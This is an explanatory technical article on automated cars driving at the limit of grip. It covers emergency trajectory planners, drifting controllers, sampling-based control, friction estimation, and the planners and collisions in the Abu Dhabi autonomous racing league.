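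The planner treats the car as a single point with speed V, at a sideways distance e from the nominal path, moving at an angle σ to it. It looks for the plan that covers a fixed stretch of road in the least time:

T = ∫ (1 − κe)/(V cos σ) ds

where s is distance along the path and κ is the path's curvature. Most planners work in steps of time, but this one works in steps of distance. A stationary obstacle then occupies a fixed range of s, and avoiding it means keeping e above or below a certain value over that range.

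Solving this problem exactly would take too long in an emergency, so Subosits and Gerdes approximate it near the nominal trajectory. They use linear equations of motion, a quadratic objective function and convex quadratic friction constraints. They make the objective convex by replacing any downward curvature with a very slight upward curvature. In the resulting convex problem, any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted, and a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best.

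The solver usually took 10 to 12 milliseconds on the car's computer. In the slowest case, the new trajectory reached the car's controller within 20 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 0.6 m. The 20 milliseconds don't include the time sensors would need to find the obstacle.

The planner uses a crude model of the car's motion but a fairly detailed model of its grip. Braking shifts weight to the front wheels and leaves the rear ones with less grip, so the planner gives each axle its own friction circle. For some combinations of turning and braking or accelerating, this lowers the available acceleration by almost 10 per cent. The planner also accounts for hills, because a car presses on the road less at a crest and more in a dip. On some circuits, Subosits and Gerdes saw this load change by more than 25 per cent at speeds as low as 15 m/s.

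Every plan must rejoin the nominal path at a speed that lets the car handle the road ahead, which guards against the short-horizon problem in MPC. The planner treats the car as a point, which has no heading, so a second controller steers the car along the plan and keeps it from spinning.

Subosits and Gerdes tested the planner on an automated Audi TTS at Thunderhill Raceway in California. In one test, a car-sized obstacle blocked the racing line in a hairpin bend. The friction coefficient μ was set to 0.92, very close to the real limit. The car had to move over by more than its own width, and it avoided the obstacle in every trial. The plan changed only modestly, with slightly more cornering force and later acceleration.

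In the other, harder test, the car came over a crest at motorway speed, already cornering, and the obstacle appeared slightly more than 100 m ahead, just before a hairpin. The car first straightened up, which freed grip for braking, then braked hard and turned back in more tightly than before. It passed the obstacle and made the hairpin, losing 0.93 seconds rather than the predicted 0.68. For safety, Subosits and Gerdes had set the planner's μ to 0.7, as on wet asphalt, so the car had grip in reserve.

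These tests show that a planner can look 10 seconds ahead without slowing the car's reactions, and that a real car can follow the resulting plan. They are weaker evidence that such plans prevent crashes. Before each run, the car's software was given the obstacle's exact position and which side to pass it on. The tests also included no comparison with braking alone. At μ = 0.7, a car can stop from 30 m/s in about 66 m on a level, straight road, so the car in the crest test might have stopped in time. Two staged scenarios also do not show how often real crashes call for such a manoeuvre.

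### Drifting along a chosen path

The point model works only while the tyres grip. If the rear tyres slide, the car needs a controller that controls its side-slip as well as its path. *Towards Automated Vehicle Control Beyond the Stability Limits* (Goh, Goel and Gerdes, 2019) describes one that was tested on MARTY, a modified 1981 DeLorean.

The gravel planner based on A* search relied on a table of steady drifts. Goh and colleagues derived their controller without reference to any steady drift, so the curvature, speed and side-slip angle can all keep changing. A car's direction of travel turns at the rate r + dβ/dt, where r is the yaw rate and β is the side-slip angle. To follow a path of curvature κ at speed V, that rate must equal Vκ. The car's body can rotate faster or slower than its direction of travel, which changes β. The controller follows the path by turning the direction of travel,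 and uses yaw acceleration to control the side-slip angle. It then inverts a nonlinear model of the car to find the steering and drive force that produce both.

The controller has two inputs, steering and drive, so it can hold only two quantities and doesn't directly control speed. Goh's thesis argues that it doesn't need to, because the coupling between forward and sideways motion makes the speed settle by itself. But controlling the speed may well be useful in an emergency. *In complete control*, another Stanford thesis on the same car, adds the brakes as a third input. On a given curve, this expands the possible combinations of speed and side-slip angle from a single line to a whole area.

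Goh and colleagues report that MARTY closely followed a trajectory with varying curvature, speed and side-slip. They also ran the car without the part of the controller that regulates the speed of the spinning rear wheels, which showed how much the method depends on it.

This controller follows a drift that has been planned separately. With nonlinear MPC, the car can plan and control the drift in one step. "Nonlinear" means that the prediction includes the fall in tyre force beyond the handling limit. The solver uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each input would alter the objective function. Beyond the limit, the gradient for steering changes sign, so the solver can reduce the steering angle.

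Toyota Europe's *Can we prevent car crashes even in extreme circumstances?* (2022) reports that on 2 February 2022, Toyota Research Institute used this method to drift a modified Toyota Supra around obstacles on a closed track. The car computed a new trajectory 20 times per second. It could move smoothly from a changing drift back to normal grip while staying within the edges of the road, which would be essential in an emergency because the driver wants the slide to end.

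*Adaptive Learning-based Model Predictive Control Strategy for Drift Vehicles* (2025) warns that the commands needed to follow a path precisely may take the car out of its drift. In MPC, the designer sets weights that determine whether following the path or holding the drift takes priority. For avoiding a crash, the path should presumably come first. Meijer also applied nonlinear MPC to drifting in *Automated Control Beyond the Limits of Friction*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, and tested it on a BMW production car.

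### Two cars drifting together

On 23 July 2024, Toyota Research Institute and Stanford announced that two automated Supras had drifted in tandem. The institute wrote the software for the lead car, which held a drift along a set path, and Stanford wrote it for the chase car, which had to drift alongside without touching the lead car. Each car solved its nonlinear model predictive control (MPC) problem up to 50 times per second. According to Stanford Engineering's *AI-directed, driverless drift*, the cars came within 10 inches (25 cm) of each other at times and reached 35 mph (56 km/h).

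That article calls both cars driverless, but Wolverton, in *Tandem Drifting on Autopilot* (2025), reports that each had a driver aboard while software controlled the car. Wolverton counts about 12 to 15 successful tests, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts.

Toyota Research Institute presents the second car as a step towards reacting to other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The chase car had to adapt to another moving car at very close range, which none of the earlier tests required. But the two cars exchanged their positions and planned trajectories over a dedicated WiFi network, which largely removed the need to predict what the other car would do. That prediction is the hardest part of an encounter on a public road, where pedestrians don't transmit their plans.

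Gerdes told Wolverton that both teams had since tried the drifting software on icy roads, and that it found ways to increase safety with the hardware of an ordinary production car. Such safety gains are closer to the research's stated purpose than drifting is, but the article gives no measurements.

### Random rollouts on the AutoRally car

Researchers at Georgia Tech reached the handling limit without computing gradients. Their method, model predictive path integral control, simulates many random variations of the current plan and averages them, giving the better ones more weight. *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) tested it on AutoRally, a 22 kg, one-fifth-scale electric car, on a roughly oval dirt track.

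At each update, the program starts with the sequence of steering and throttle commands left over from the last update. It adds random changes to make a thousand or more new sequences, and simulates each one for two seconds. Such a simulated drive is called a rollout. Each rollout receives a cost S for straying from the middle of the track, missing the target speed or sliding too much. Its weight is

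w = exp(−(S − S_min)/λ), divided by the sum of all the weights

where S_min is the lowest cost found. The new plan is the old one plus the weighted average of the random changes. The car carries out the first command and the program starts again, 40 times per second.

The parameter λ, which Williams and colleagues set to 12.5, determines how selective the average is. If three rollouts have costs of 100, 112.5 and 150, their weights are 72, 27 and 1 per cent. A much smaller λ would give the best rollout nearly all the weight, and the plan might jump about from one update to the next, while a much larger λ would count bad rollouts almost as much as good ones. Leaving the track added a penalty of up to 10,000, enough to reduce a rollout's weight to almost zero.

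The method simulated 1,200 rollouts of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times per second, which required about 4.8 million evaluations of the car model per second. A graphics processor on the car ran the rollouts in parallel. The model was a small neural network trained on 30 minutes of human driving, which included deliberate slides.

Williams and colleagues recorded more than 1,700 laps. With target speeds of 6 and 8.5 m/s, the car completed every valid lap in both directions. With a target of 11 m/s, well beyond what the track allowed, it completed every anticlockwise lap, at up to 9.06 m/s, but only 76 per cent of clockwise laps. The clockwise laps failed because the network predicted that the car would oversteer when it actually understeered, so the car ran wide and hit the barrier. The human driver had apparently driven slightly differently in the two directions, and the network had learned the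 clockwise turns less well.

They also tested the cross-entropy method, which takes a plain average of the best 20 per cent of rollouts. Driving anticlockwise at the highest target speed, it was faster than the exponential formula, with laps of 8.42 seconds against 9.27, but it completed only 66 per cent of its laps. Some rollouts in the best fifth may still leave the track, and the plain average counts them as much as the others, whereas the exponential formula gives them almost no weight.

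Averaging can still produce an unsteady plan. *An Online Learning Approach to Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes tests of a related method on the same type of car. When each update fully replaced the old plan, the car often wobbled, turned around once, and crashed in one trial. With a step size of 0.6, which keeps part of the old plan, it drove smoothly.

Gradients make better use of each calculation than random sampling because they show the solver how to change every input at once, while sampling finds good sequences by luck. This is one reason Subosits and Gerdes could plan 10 seconds ahead and the AutoRally car planned two. Two seconds is enough on a small track at 9 m/s, but at 30 m/s it covers only 60 m. However, path integral control can handle penalties that jump suddenly, such as the one at the edge of the track, where a gradient is no help.

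Gradient-based optimisation may also be better suited to sustained drifts. Williams and colleagues note that useful rollouts are hard to find for a very unstable system, and that a car is usually not unstable. However, MARTY is unstable in a deep drift. The AutoRally car slid through corners, but its cost function heavily penalised side-slip angles above 0.75 radians (43 degrees). The Stanford and Georgia Tech tests used different cars, surfaces and tasks, so their results don't settle which method is better.

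### Local optima and solver failure

An optimiser's answer is only locally best, so Subosits and Gerdes have another program choose which side of an obstacle to pass. An alternative is to solve the problem once for each side and keep the better plan. At 12 milliseconds per solution, that would take 24 milliseconds, or less with two processors. On a crowded street, three obstacles would give up to eight combinations, which would take up to 96 milliseconds to solve, so a first guess from graph search may be better there.

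Random sampling explores both sides of an obstacle at once, but averaging the rollouts can steer the car into it. If the good rollouts are split equally between steering left and steering right, their average goes straight ahead. Usually one side will score slightly better and the exponential weights will amplify the difference, but the formula doesn't guarantee a clear choice in time.

A solver may also find no plan that satisfies every limit, which in an emergency would leave the car without instructions. Subosits and Gerdes reasonably prefer a plan that is slightly too demanding to no plan, so they let the planner exceed the stated friction coefficient but penalise an increase of 0.01 as heavily as a loss of 10 seconds. In the crest test, the planner exceeded the coefficient at the first seven points of the plan, by at most 0.015, or about 2 per cent of the grip.

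This solution has a drawback when a collision is unavoidable. Because the planner can exceed the friction limit but not cross the boundary around the obstacle, it would return a trajectory that clears the obstacle by assuming more grip than is available. The car would then run wide and might hit the obstacle faster than if it had braked. A sensible safeguard would be to check how much extra friction a plan assumes and brake if it is too much.

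Path integral control handles this case better in principle, because it treats a collision as a very large penalty and can still compare bad outcomes. However, if a bump throws the car off course, all the rollouts based on the old plan may leave the track. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty for departures further in the future, and generated just under 1 per cent of the rollouts without using the old plan. The car recovered after it hit a large hole and its wheels left the ground.

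### Friction that the car has not yet used

All these planners need to know how much grip is available, and gentle driving reveals very little about it. The tyre model in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why. At small slip, force depends mainly on the tyre's stiffness, and friction enters only through small corrections. Suppose a car is using a fifth of its grip at μ = 0.9. If μ were 0.5 instead, nearly half the grip would be gone, but under this model the same slip would give only about 6 per cent less force, which would be easy to mistake for sensor noise or a soft tyre.

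Zhou and colleagues cite experiments by Laurense, Goh and Gerdes (2017) in which a conventional path-tracking controller, driving near the limit of grip, needed to know the friction coefficient to within about 2 per cent. Laurense and colleagues concluded that existing real-time estimators weren't that accurate, and designed a controller that doesn't need such a precise estimate. It holds the front tyres at the slip angle where they give the most force, whatever that force is, and follows the path by adjusting speed. The test car held a circle at the limit without knowing the friction in advance. A sudden swerve leaves much less time to correct the path by adjusting speed.

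The simplest way to handle uncertain friction is to plan with a deliberately low value. Subosits and Gerdes point out that this still gives usable trajectories, whereas too high a value gives trajectories that the car can't follow. But a low value also loses part of the benefit of driving at the limit. If the planner assumes μ = 0.5 on a road where it is 0.9, the car gives up 44 per cent of its braking.

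Recent research tries to learn friction while the car is driving. Zhou and colleagues' program compares wheel slip with acceleration 200 times per second and sends its estimate to a planner that runs 50 times per second. It also measures how much extra force the tyre produces as slip increases. When this falls below a threshold, the tyre is close to saturation and the data no longer fit the model, so the program stops learning and gradually moves its estimate towards the lowest friction assumed possible. In simulations with μ between 0.2 and 1.05, the car took 24.4 per cent less time than with a conservative baseline. The method is meant for cars that stay below the friction limit, so it suits ordinary swerves better than drifts.

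The controller in *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) predicts the car's motion from recordings of earlier drives on slippery and grippy surfaces, without estimating friction. It looks for a weighted mixture of recordings that reproduces the car's last few moments, then applies the same weights to what happened next in each recording. The prediction error was at most 1.5 times the error with recordings made at the correct friction, compared with 2.2 to 3.4 times when all the recordings came from the wrong friction. Tests on small-scale cars supported the simulations.

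The method is weakest at the start of a manoeuvre. While the car drives straight, recordings from both surfaces match its recent motion equally well, although the same steering command would have different results on each surface. Beerwerth and colleagues call this misattribution and expect it to be brief, but an emergency swerve lasts only 1 to 1.5 seconds, so even a brief error at the start could decide the outcome.

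A car could also use vision to estimate friction before its tyres reach a surface, which none of the other sources can do. *Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) uses vision to supply a starting estimate of friction, because methods that fit a tyre model during driving are extremely sensitive to their starting values. Vision can't measure force, however, so the car still has to correct the estimate as it drives.

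Drifting provides much more data about the limit, since the tyres are already at it. *Drifting with Unknown Tires* (2024) presents a controller that learns online with neural networks and can start and hold a drift in a production car after changes to the car have made the original model inaccurate. The tandem cars also used a neural network as their tyre model, trained on data from every trip to the track. Gerdes said that conditions there can change dramatically within minutes when the sun goes down. Learning between trips can prepare a car for evening conditions at Thunderhill, but not for a patch of ice it has never driven on.

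### Surprising other drivers

Even a perfectly executed swerve may startle people nearby. In the 2 m sidestep, the car enters the next lane in about a second, leaving a driver there hardly any time to react. That driver may brake, swerve into someone else, or hit the automated car from behind. An emergency stop can also surprise people, and the driver behind may be too close to stop, but brake lights are familiar and the car stays in its own lane. A last-moment swerve can also reveal the obstacle to the driver behind, who then has even less room to avoid it.

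A planner should swerve only into space that is certain to stay empty. Subosits and Gerdes's method doesn't yet do this in traffic. Its simple limits on sideways position work for stationary obstacles, since a parked car blocks the same stretch of road throughout. The stretch that a moving car blocks depends on when the automated car arrives, and accounting for that timing could remove the convexity that makes the solver fast. If the planner misjudges the gap, the car may hit someone who was never in danger from the original obstacle.

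## The Abu Dhabi race cars: a winning planner and two collisions

The Stanford planner avoided stationary obstacles. In the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), several driverless cars race each other at up to 250 km/h, and each has to predict what the others will do. A team from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) won the league's first final in April 2024 with a planner that samples many short trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. Earlier in the same event, TUM's car had crashed into a rival that braked sooner than expected. Two years later, at Imola in Italy, another team's car ran into a rival that was making an emergency stop.

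### The 2024 event

*Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes TUM's software and the event. Eight teams competed at the Yas Marina Circuit for prizes worth $2.25 million. The league supplied the cars, single-seat Dallaras with 550 horsepower and slick tyres, and the teams wrote the software. Each driverless car carried three lidars (laser scanners), four radars, seven cameras and a satellite receiver. In RACER's *A2RL takes autonomous racing to the next level at Imola* (2026), Alessandro Tucci, an executive at the league's organiser, says that all the sensors are on the cars and none are around the track. A car therefore receives information about a stopped rival only from its own sensors or from a race control warning.

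The eight-lap final took about an hour and included spins and a stranded car, according to Smithsonian magazine. At TUM's best pace, eight laps would take 16 minutes. PoliMOVE, the team from the Politecnico di Milano, started first and led early on, according to RACER's *Autonomous racing completes a world first* (2024). Its race ended in a spin at more than 240 km/h, according to TechCamp@POLIMI. The car from Unimore, the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, led until the last lap and finished third.

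TUM's car started third and won by overtaking on the inside of turn 5. Every session began on cold tyres, which grip less than warm ones. Hoffmann and colleagues credit the win partly to TUM driving faster than its rivals on cold tyres. PoliMOVE's spin also helped by removing one of the two cars ahead.

### The racing line and the grip map

Before the race, an optimisation program computes the racing line, which is the path and speeds that give the shortest lap. Like Subosits and Gerdes's planner, it treats the car as a point with limited acceleration. The limits depend on hills and dips, and they rise with speed because the wings produce downforce. At Yas Marina the car reached about 20 m/s², more than twice what a road car can reach on dry asphalt.

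Grip also varies around the track. Hoffmann and colleagues cite measurements in which it commonly changed by 50 per cent from place to place. Their software therefore divides the track into cells according to the distance s along the racing line and the distance n to the side of it. Each cell has a multiplier θ, and together the cells form the grip map:

a_max(s, n) = θ(s, n) × ã_max(v, a_z)

Here ã_max is the general limit for the car at speed v and vertical acceleration a_z. The same multiplier applies to the limits along the car and across it. If the general limit is 18 m/s² and a cell has θ = 0.8, the car may use 14.4 m/s² there, so it takes the same curve about 11 per cent slower.

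Cells away from the racing line can have lower values, because debris collects there and the team had less data. This makes the car more cautious when it overtakes, since overtaking usually means leaving the line.

The limits in the map depend on the software as well as the road. The team raised them corner by corner, starting with slow corners and those with plenty of run-off, and kept them low where the controller performed poorly. A low value may therefore reflect dust on the asphalt or a controller that handles that corner badly. The cause makes no difference to the lap time, but another car could not simply reuse the map on the same track.

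The team corrected the racing line in a similar way. Where the car strayed from the line by the same amount on every lap, they moved the edge of the track in the optimiser to compensate. They also capped the car's speed where a short burst of acceleration between two corners unsettled it, because the optimiser models steady cornering and not such brief effects.

All this took a lot of manual work, and Hoffmann and colleagues would like future cars to build the map while driving. That would also help when conditions change. A separate model already adjusted the plan as the tyres warmed up, but a map made from dry test laps would be unreliable in the rain and hail that the teams met while testing at Imola in 2026.

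### Sampling four seconds ahead

During the race, the planner samples candidate trajectories 4 seconds long, which cover up to 280 m at 70 m/s (252 km/h). A fifth-order polynomial describes the car's sideways distance from the racing line. Its six coefficients are enough to fix the sideways position, speed and acceleration at both the start and the end. The car's progress along the line is described by a fourth-order polynomial, whose five coefficients are enough if the planner leaves the final position along the track free.

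To move 3 m sideways in 4 seconds and finish parallel to the racing line, for example, the car follows

n(t) = 3(10u³ − 15u⁴ + 6u⁵), with u = t/4

At its peak, this move adds about 1.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration to what the bend requires. If the bend requires 14 m/s² and the grip map allows 15, the total of 15.1 exceeds the limit.

Some candidate trajectories change speed as smoothly as possible. Others copy features of the racing line, such as its braking points, which a polynomial would smooth out. The planner also places more candidates near the racing line, where small corrections matter most.

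It then applies four checks to each candidate. The trajectory must not turn more tightly than the car can steer, leave the track, break a speed limit from race control, or exceed the acceleration limits in the grip map. The last check allows a small margin over the limits, so the sideways move in the example might still pass.

The planner scores each remaining candidate by adding up six weighted penalties. Three are for differences from the racing line in sideways position, speed and curvature. The other three are for small breaches of the acceleration limit, the risk of a collision, and closeness to the predicted positions of other cars. The planner draws an ellipse around each rival that grows with speed and raises the penalty for passing nearby.

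The planner penalises breaches of the acceleration limit but does not forbid them, so it can choose one if that makes a collision less likely. This is sensible where the map slightly understates the tyres' grip. Where the map is accurate, the car may run wide, as it may with Subosits and Gerdes's softened friction limit.

The 4-second horizon is about as long as the car needs to stop from 70 m/s. Braking at 20 m/s², it stops in 3.5 seconds, but it loses downforce and therefore grip as it slows, and at an average of 15 m/s² the stop takes 4.7 seconds. A plan that ends halfway through an overtake may also have no known continuation, unlike one that ends on the racing line at the racing line's speed. Hoffmann and colleagues say they had difficulty ensuring that each plan would leave the car with another feasible plan afterwards. Formal checks of a race planner would have to establish this property,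 called recursive feasibility.

### Following the plan, and three ways to stop

A tube MPC follows the chosen trajectory and keeps the car inside a corridor, or tube, around it, allowing for a certain amount of disturbance. For example, if wind, bumps and model errors can push the car 0.5 m off its path, the controller aims to keep the car at least 0.5 m inside the edge of the tube. Simpler controllers below it turn the requested accelerations into steering, throttle and brake commands. Anti-lock braking and traction control intervene when a tyre slips too much.

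An earlier version of the controller approximated the friction circle with a diamond, which is easy to compute with but leaves some grip unused when the car brakes and turns together. With a limit of 20 m/s², the diamond allows a car braking and turning equally hard only 10 m/s² for each, or 14.1 m/s² combined. TUM changed to an octagon. A regular octagon inside the circle falls short of it by at most 8 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the diamond. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the change significantly improved their lap time.

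TUM's fastest pre-qualification lap took 118.985 seconds, the second-best time of the eight teams. The car reached about 70 m/s and stayed within 1 m of its planned path except at turn 3. Hoffmann and colleagues report a final gap of less than 10 per cent to Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver. Politecnico di Milano gives PoliMOVE's best lap as 117.854 seconds, 12 per cent longer than Kvyat's. By Milan's figures, Kvyat's lap would have taken about 105 seconds, and TUM's pre-qualification lap would be 13 per cent longer. The two teams' percentages must therefore come from different comparisons.

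When something fails, the software chooses between three kinds of stop, depending on which module has failed and how badly:

- In a safe stop, the car slows to a halt but continues to replan, so it can still steer around other cars.
- In an emergency stop, it switches to the last safe emergency trajectory, which the planner computes alongside the normal one, and brakes as hard as it can.
- In a hard emergency, the software can no longer drive safely, so the car applies all its brakes and points its wheels straight ahead.

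The hard emergency is a last resort because it straightens the wheels, which can take the car off the road in a bend. If a car rounding a curve of 120 m radius at 40 m/s straightens its wheels and brakes at 15 m/s², it stops after 53 m, about 11 m outside the curve. A race track usually has gravel or asphalt there, but a road may have a pavement or oncoming traffic.

### The collision TUM did not predict

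TUM's crash happened in the attack-and-defend contest, in which two cars start one behind the other and the second tries to overtake. TUM's software predicted that the car ahead would head for the inside of the corner and planned to follow it through turns 6 and 7. The other car braked earlier than predicted, and the two collided.

The software predicted a single trajectory for each rival. It first computed a racing line for the rival, on the reasonable assumption that every team wants the fastest lap. If the rival was 40 per cent of the way from that line to the edge of the track, the software predicted it would stay at 40 per cent. Likewise, it predicted that a car at 90 per cent of the racing line's speed would stay at 90 per cent. During an overtake, it instead predicted that the car in front would keep the same distance from the edge of the track, because the league's rules require the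 leading car to leave enough space if that space was there when the attempt began.

This works well unless a rival brakes early. A car that slows from speed v₁ to v₂ for a corner, and starts braking ρ seconds sooner than predicted, ends up (v₁ − v₂)ρ behind its predicted position. For example, a car that slows from 60 to 30 m/s and brakes 0.3 seconds early ends up 9 m further back, nearly two car lengths. These speeds are illustrative, because Hoffmann and colleagues don't give the speeds in the crash. Replanning helps once the rival's speed starts to drop, but by then a car following closely has already lost part of the distance it needs.

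A planner could instead consider several possible trajectories for each rival. Hoffmann and colleagues go further and suggest methods from game theory, in which each car's plan takes the others' responses into account, because a rival's choice may depend on what TUM's car does. For example, a driver who sees a car diving to the inside may yield or defend the corner. A prediction made before the planner chooses a manoeuvre cannot capture this dependence.

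Hoffmann and colleagues also found a weakness in their testing. Every car in their multi-car simulations ran TUM's own software. The team varied the settings, but the simulated rivals still behaved alike in many ways, and a planner can race very well against itself yet be unprepared for how other teams' cars brake. They propose a simulator shared between teams. Before the final, they simulated many more overtakes, and their car had no further collision. One race is not enough to tell whether the new settings were responsible.

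### Imola, 5 September 2026

The league's first race outside Abu Dhabi had five cars and lasted 12 laps. According to a brief trade-press account, *A2RL holds Europe's first multi-car autonomous race at Imola* (Awan, 2026), TUM's car returned to the pits from the formation lap with a technical issue. Unimore's car was leading when another technical issue stopped it. PoliMOVE's car, "within a second" behind, hit it from the rear, and both were out. The car from Kinetiz, a team based in the United Arab Emirates, took the lead and won by 10.963 seconds over Constructor Racing, the only other finisher (NTU Singapore, *Singapore team wins world's first multi-car autonomous race in Europe*, 2026).

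According to a Portuguese blog post, *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros* (Martins, 2026), Unimore's car lost its lidar and radar data at Rivazza, a difficult sequence of corners. It could no longer determine its exact position, so it began a safety stop and braked at about 1 g (9.8 m/s²). PoliMOVE's car, only 1.5 seconds behind, detected it and began evasive action but had too little time and space to avoid a collision. Awan's account is compatible with most of this but gives a shorter gap and no cause for the stop.

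Martins's explanation is incomplete, because a gap of 1.5 seconds should normally be enough. Suppose both cars travel at speed v in a straight line and can brake at the same rate a. The follower is τ seconds behind and takes ρ seconds to react. It avoids a collision if the distance it needs is less than its gap plus the leader's stopping distance:

vρ + v²/(2a) < vτ + v²/(2a)

The braking terms and the speed cancel, which leaves ρ < τ. Under these assumptions, PoliMOVE's car had 1.5 seconds to react. It could probably brake harder than 1 g, since TUM's car reached about 2 g in 2024, and that would have given it more time.

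At least one of the assumptions must therefore have been wrong. The cars may have been going at different speeds. If the leader had already begun to slow when the stop started, the follower was closing on it. The follower may also have been cornering, which leaves less grip for braking.

Cornering matters less than one might expect, because a car that slows down in a bend needs less grip to turn and can brake harder from moment to moment. For a car that stays on a curve of radius R, with a total acceleration limit A, the stopping distance is

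(R/2) × arcsin(v²/(RA))

At the cornering limit, v² equals RA and the stopping distance is πR/4. In a straight line, the car would stop from the same speed in R/2. Cornering at the limit therefore makes the stop at most 57 per cent longer.

The table shows how long PoliMOVE's car could have waited before braking for each of the two reported gaps. Neither account gives the speeds, so the calculation assumes the follower was travelling at 50 m/s (180 km/h) and could use 15 m/s² of grip, while the leader braked at 9.8 m/s².

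| Situation of the following car | Longest safe delay, 1.5 s gap | Longest safe delay, 1.0 s gap |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, same speed as the leader | 2.4 s | 1.9 s |
| Straight line, 10 m/s faster than the leader | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Cornering at the limit, same speed | 1.4 s | 0.9 s |
| Cornering at the limit, 10 m/s faster | 0.5 s | 0.0 s |

Race timing normally measures gaps from nose to nose, so the length of the leading car takes about another 0.1 seconds off each figure.

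A follower that reacted quickly could have avoided the crash while either cornering or closing at 10 m/s, but the two together would have left it very little time. If Awan's shorter gap is correct, the crash may have been unavoidable from the moment Unimore's car began to stop. If Martins's gap is correct, a car that reacted within 0.3 seconds should have stopped in time even with both factors present, which suggests that late recognition was part of the cause. This is an inference from assumed speeds, and the cars' own data would be needed to settle it.

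PoliMOVE's car could plausibly have recognized the stop late even if its sensors were working perfectly. Race cars often brake harder than 1 g before corners, so the start of Unimore's stop may have looked like ordinary braking for Rivazza. If PoliMOVE's software predicted rivals' motion roughly as TUM's did in 2024, it would have predicted that the car ahead would continue around the corner at a somewhat reduced speed. If the leader keeps braking with deceleration a, a constant-speed prediction is wrong by ½at² after t seconds. At 1 g, that is 4.9 m after one second and 44 m after three. Each new prediction starts from the leader's lower speed but still assumes that the leader will stop slowing down.

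A similar crash had decided the league's 2025 final. Professional Motorsport World reports that Unimore was fighting TUM for the win when the two came up behind Constructor's last-placed car, and Unimore hit it from behind in mid-corner. Autosport adds that Constructor's car had faltered and stopped in the corner, and that Unimore's had tried to avoid it. So in each of the league's first three years, a car ran into the back of one that had slowed unexpectedly, which is the situation where predicting rivals from their racing line is least accurate.

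### When a safe stop endangers the car behind

When an automated car can't drive normally, it may stop or pull over, which engineers call a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Unimore's stop was a reasonable example. A race car that has lost both lidar and radar can't detect its rivals properly, and it may not be able to locate itself either, since satellite reception is patchy on some circuits. (At Yas Marina, TUM's car relied on matching lidar and radar data to a stored map where reception was poor.) Continuing at racing speed could have caused a worse crash. But while stopping reduced the risk to Unimore's car, it also left that car moving slowly on the racing line, just in front of another one.

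The same conflict can arise on a motorway. An automated car might lose its sensors at 30 m/s, with a human driver 1 second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the automated car brakes at 8.8 m/s², the limit on dry asphalt, the driver behind will hit it at a closing speed of about 13 m/s (48 km/h), even if both cars brake equally hard. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the driver has time to avoid a collision, and the gap shrinks by only about 5 m before the driver's full braking widens it again.

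The gentle stop takes 10 seconds and 150 m, and the automated car's perception is impaired throughout. A heading error of 1 degree would carry it 2.6 m sideways, enough to leave its lane. How hard the car should brake therefore depends on both what it can still perceive and who is behind it.

TUM's three stops account for the first consideration, since the fault determines the level, but Hoffmann and colleagues don't mention traffic behind as a factor. In normal racing, their planner also ignores cars behind unless they are close and far enough to one side to be overtaking, because the league's rules make the car behind responsible for avoiding the one in front. That rule makes sense in a race, but a car making an emergency stop is no longer racing. It could check its rear sensors, if they still work, and brake less hard or move off the racing line when another car is close behind.

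The stopping car could also send the others an automatic message. The drifting Supras at Thunderhill exchanged their plans over WiFi, and race control can already send commands to every car in the league. A message would let the other cars tell a fault from ordinary braking, and in the hardest cases in the table a few tenths of a second decide the outcome. On public roads, hazard lights provide some of this warning, while a message would help only vehicles equipped to receive it. The remaining protection is to keep enough distance for a sudden stop, whatever its cause, as safe-distance rules require of the follower, but a race car that always did so would struggle to overtake.

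### Newer planners and the prediction problem

Research since the 2024 race has improved both driving the car at its limit and predicting what other cars will do. The benchmark by Piccinini and colleagues covers driving at the limit. It uses a RoboRacer, a one-tenth-scale car that many laboratories own, so that other groups can repeat the tests. The design is broadly similar to TUM's. An optimiser computes a racing line in advance, and the car then corrects its speed and steering as it drives.

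Its most useful result is a measure of how much each component contributed. A small neural network for steering, trained on about 18 seconds of driving, reduced the average distance from the racing line by 21 per cent and the lap time by 1.7 per cent on a simple circuit. On a harder circuit, with that network already in use, recalculating the speed during the lap reduced the lap time by 6.3 per cent. The circuits and speeds differed, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that adapting the speed matters more than steering precisely. A more elaborate path follower, with smoother curves, was slower than the simple one in all the fast tests.

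Piccinini and colleagues ran their car without opponents, so they did not test prediction, and the car got its position from an external camera system. Their benchmark therefore doesn't cover the misjudged rival that caused TUM's crash or the loss of position that reportedly stopped Unimore's car. It compares parts within one kind of planner, so it can't show whether graph search or sampling would do better.

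*Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing agent that uses a world model, a set of learned models that predict how the car will move, how much acceleration is physically possible, and how rivals will behave. The agent starts with one intended trajectory and varies its path and speed to make 36 candidates. It runs each candidate through the world model, then chooses one based on safety, feasibility and speed.

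The agent samples and scores trajectories much as TUM's planner does. It differs mainly in making a separate forecast for each candidate, including how the rival would respond to it. TUM's planner compared all its candidates with the same prediction of the rival, the weakness Hoffmann and colleagues identified after their crash.

Shan and colleagues trained the models on data from a full-size race car at up to 256.3 km/h. When the models forecast a rival's position 3 seconds ahead, the median error was 0.78 m and the average was 2.55 m. The average was more than three times the median because most forecasts were very good and a few were far off. Those few matter most for safety, because unusual moves by a rival are hard to forecast and make a collision more likely.

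In simulated races, the agent handled 88.3 per cent of its encounters with other cars successfully. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the rate in an ordinary race could be much better. The same rate would be alarming on a public road, where a car meets thousands of others in a day.

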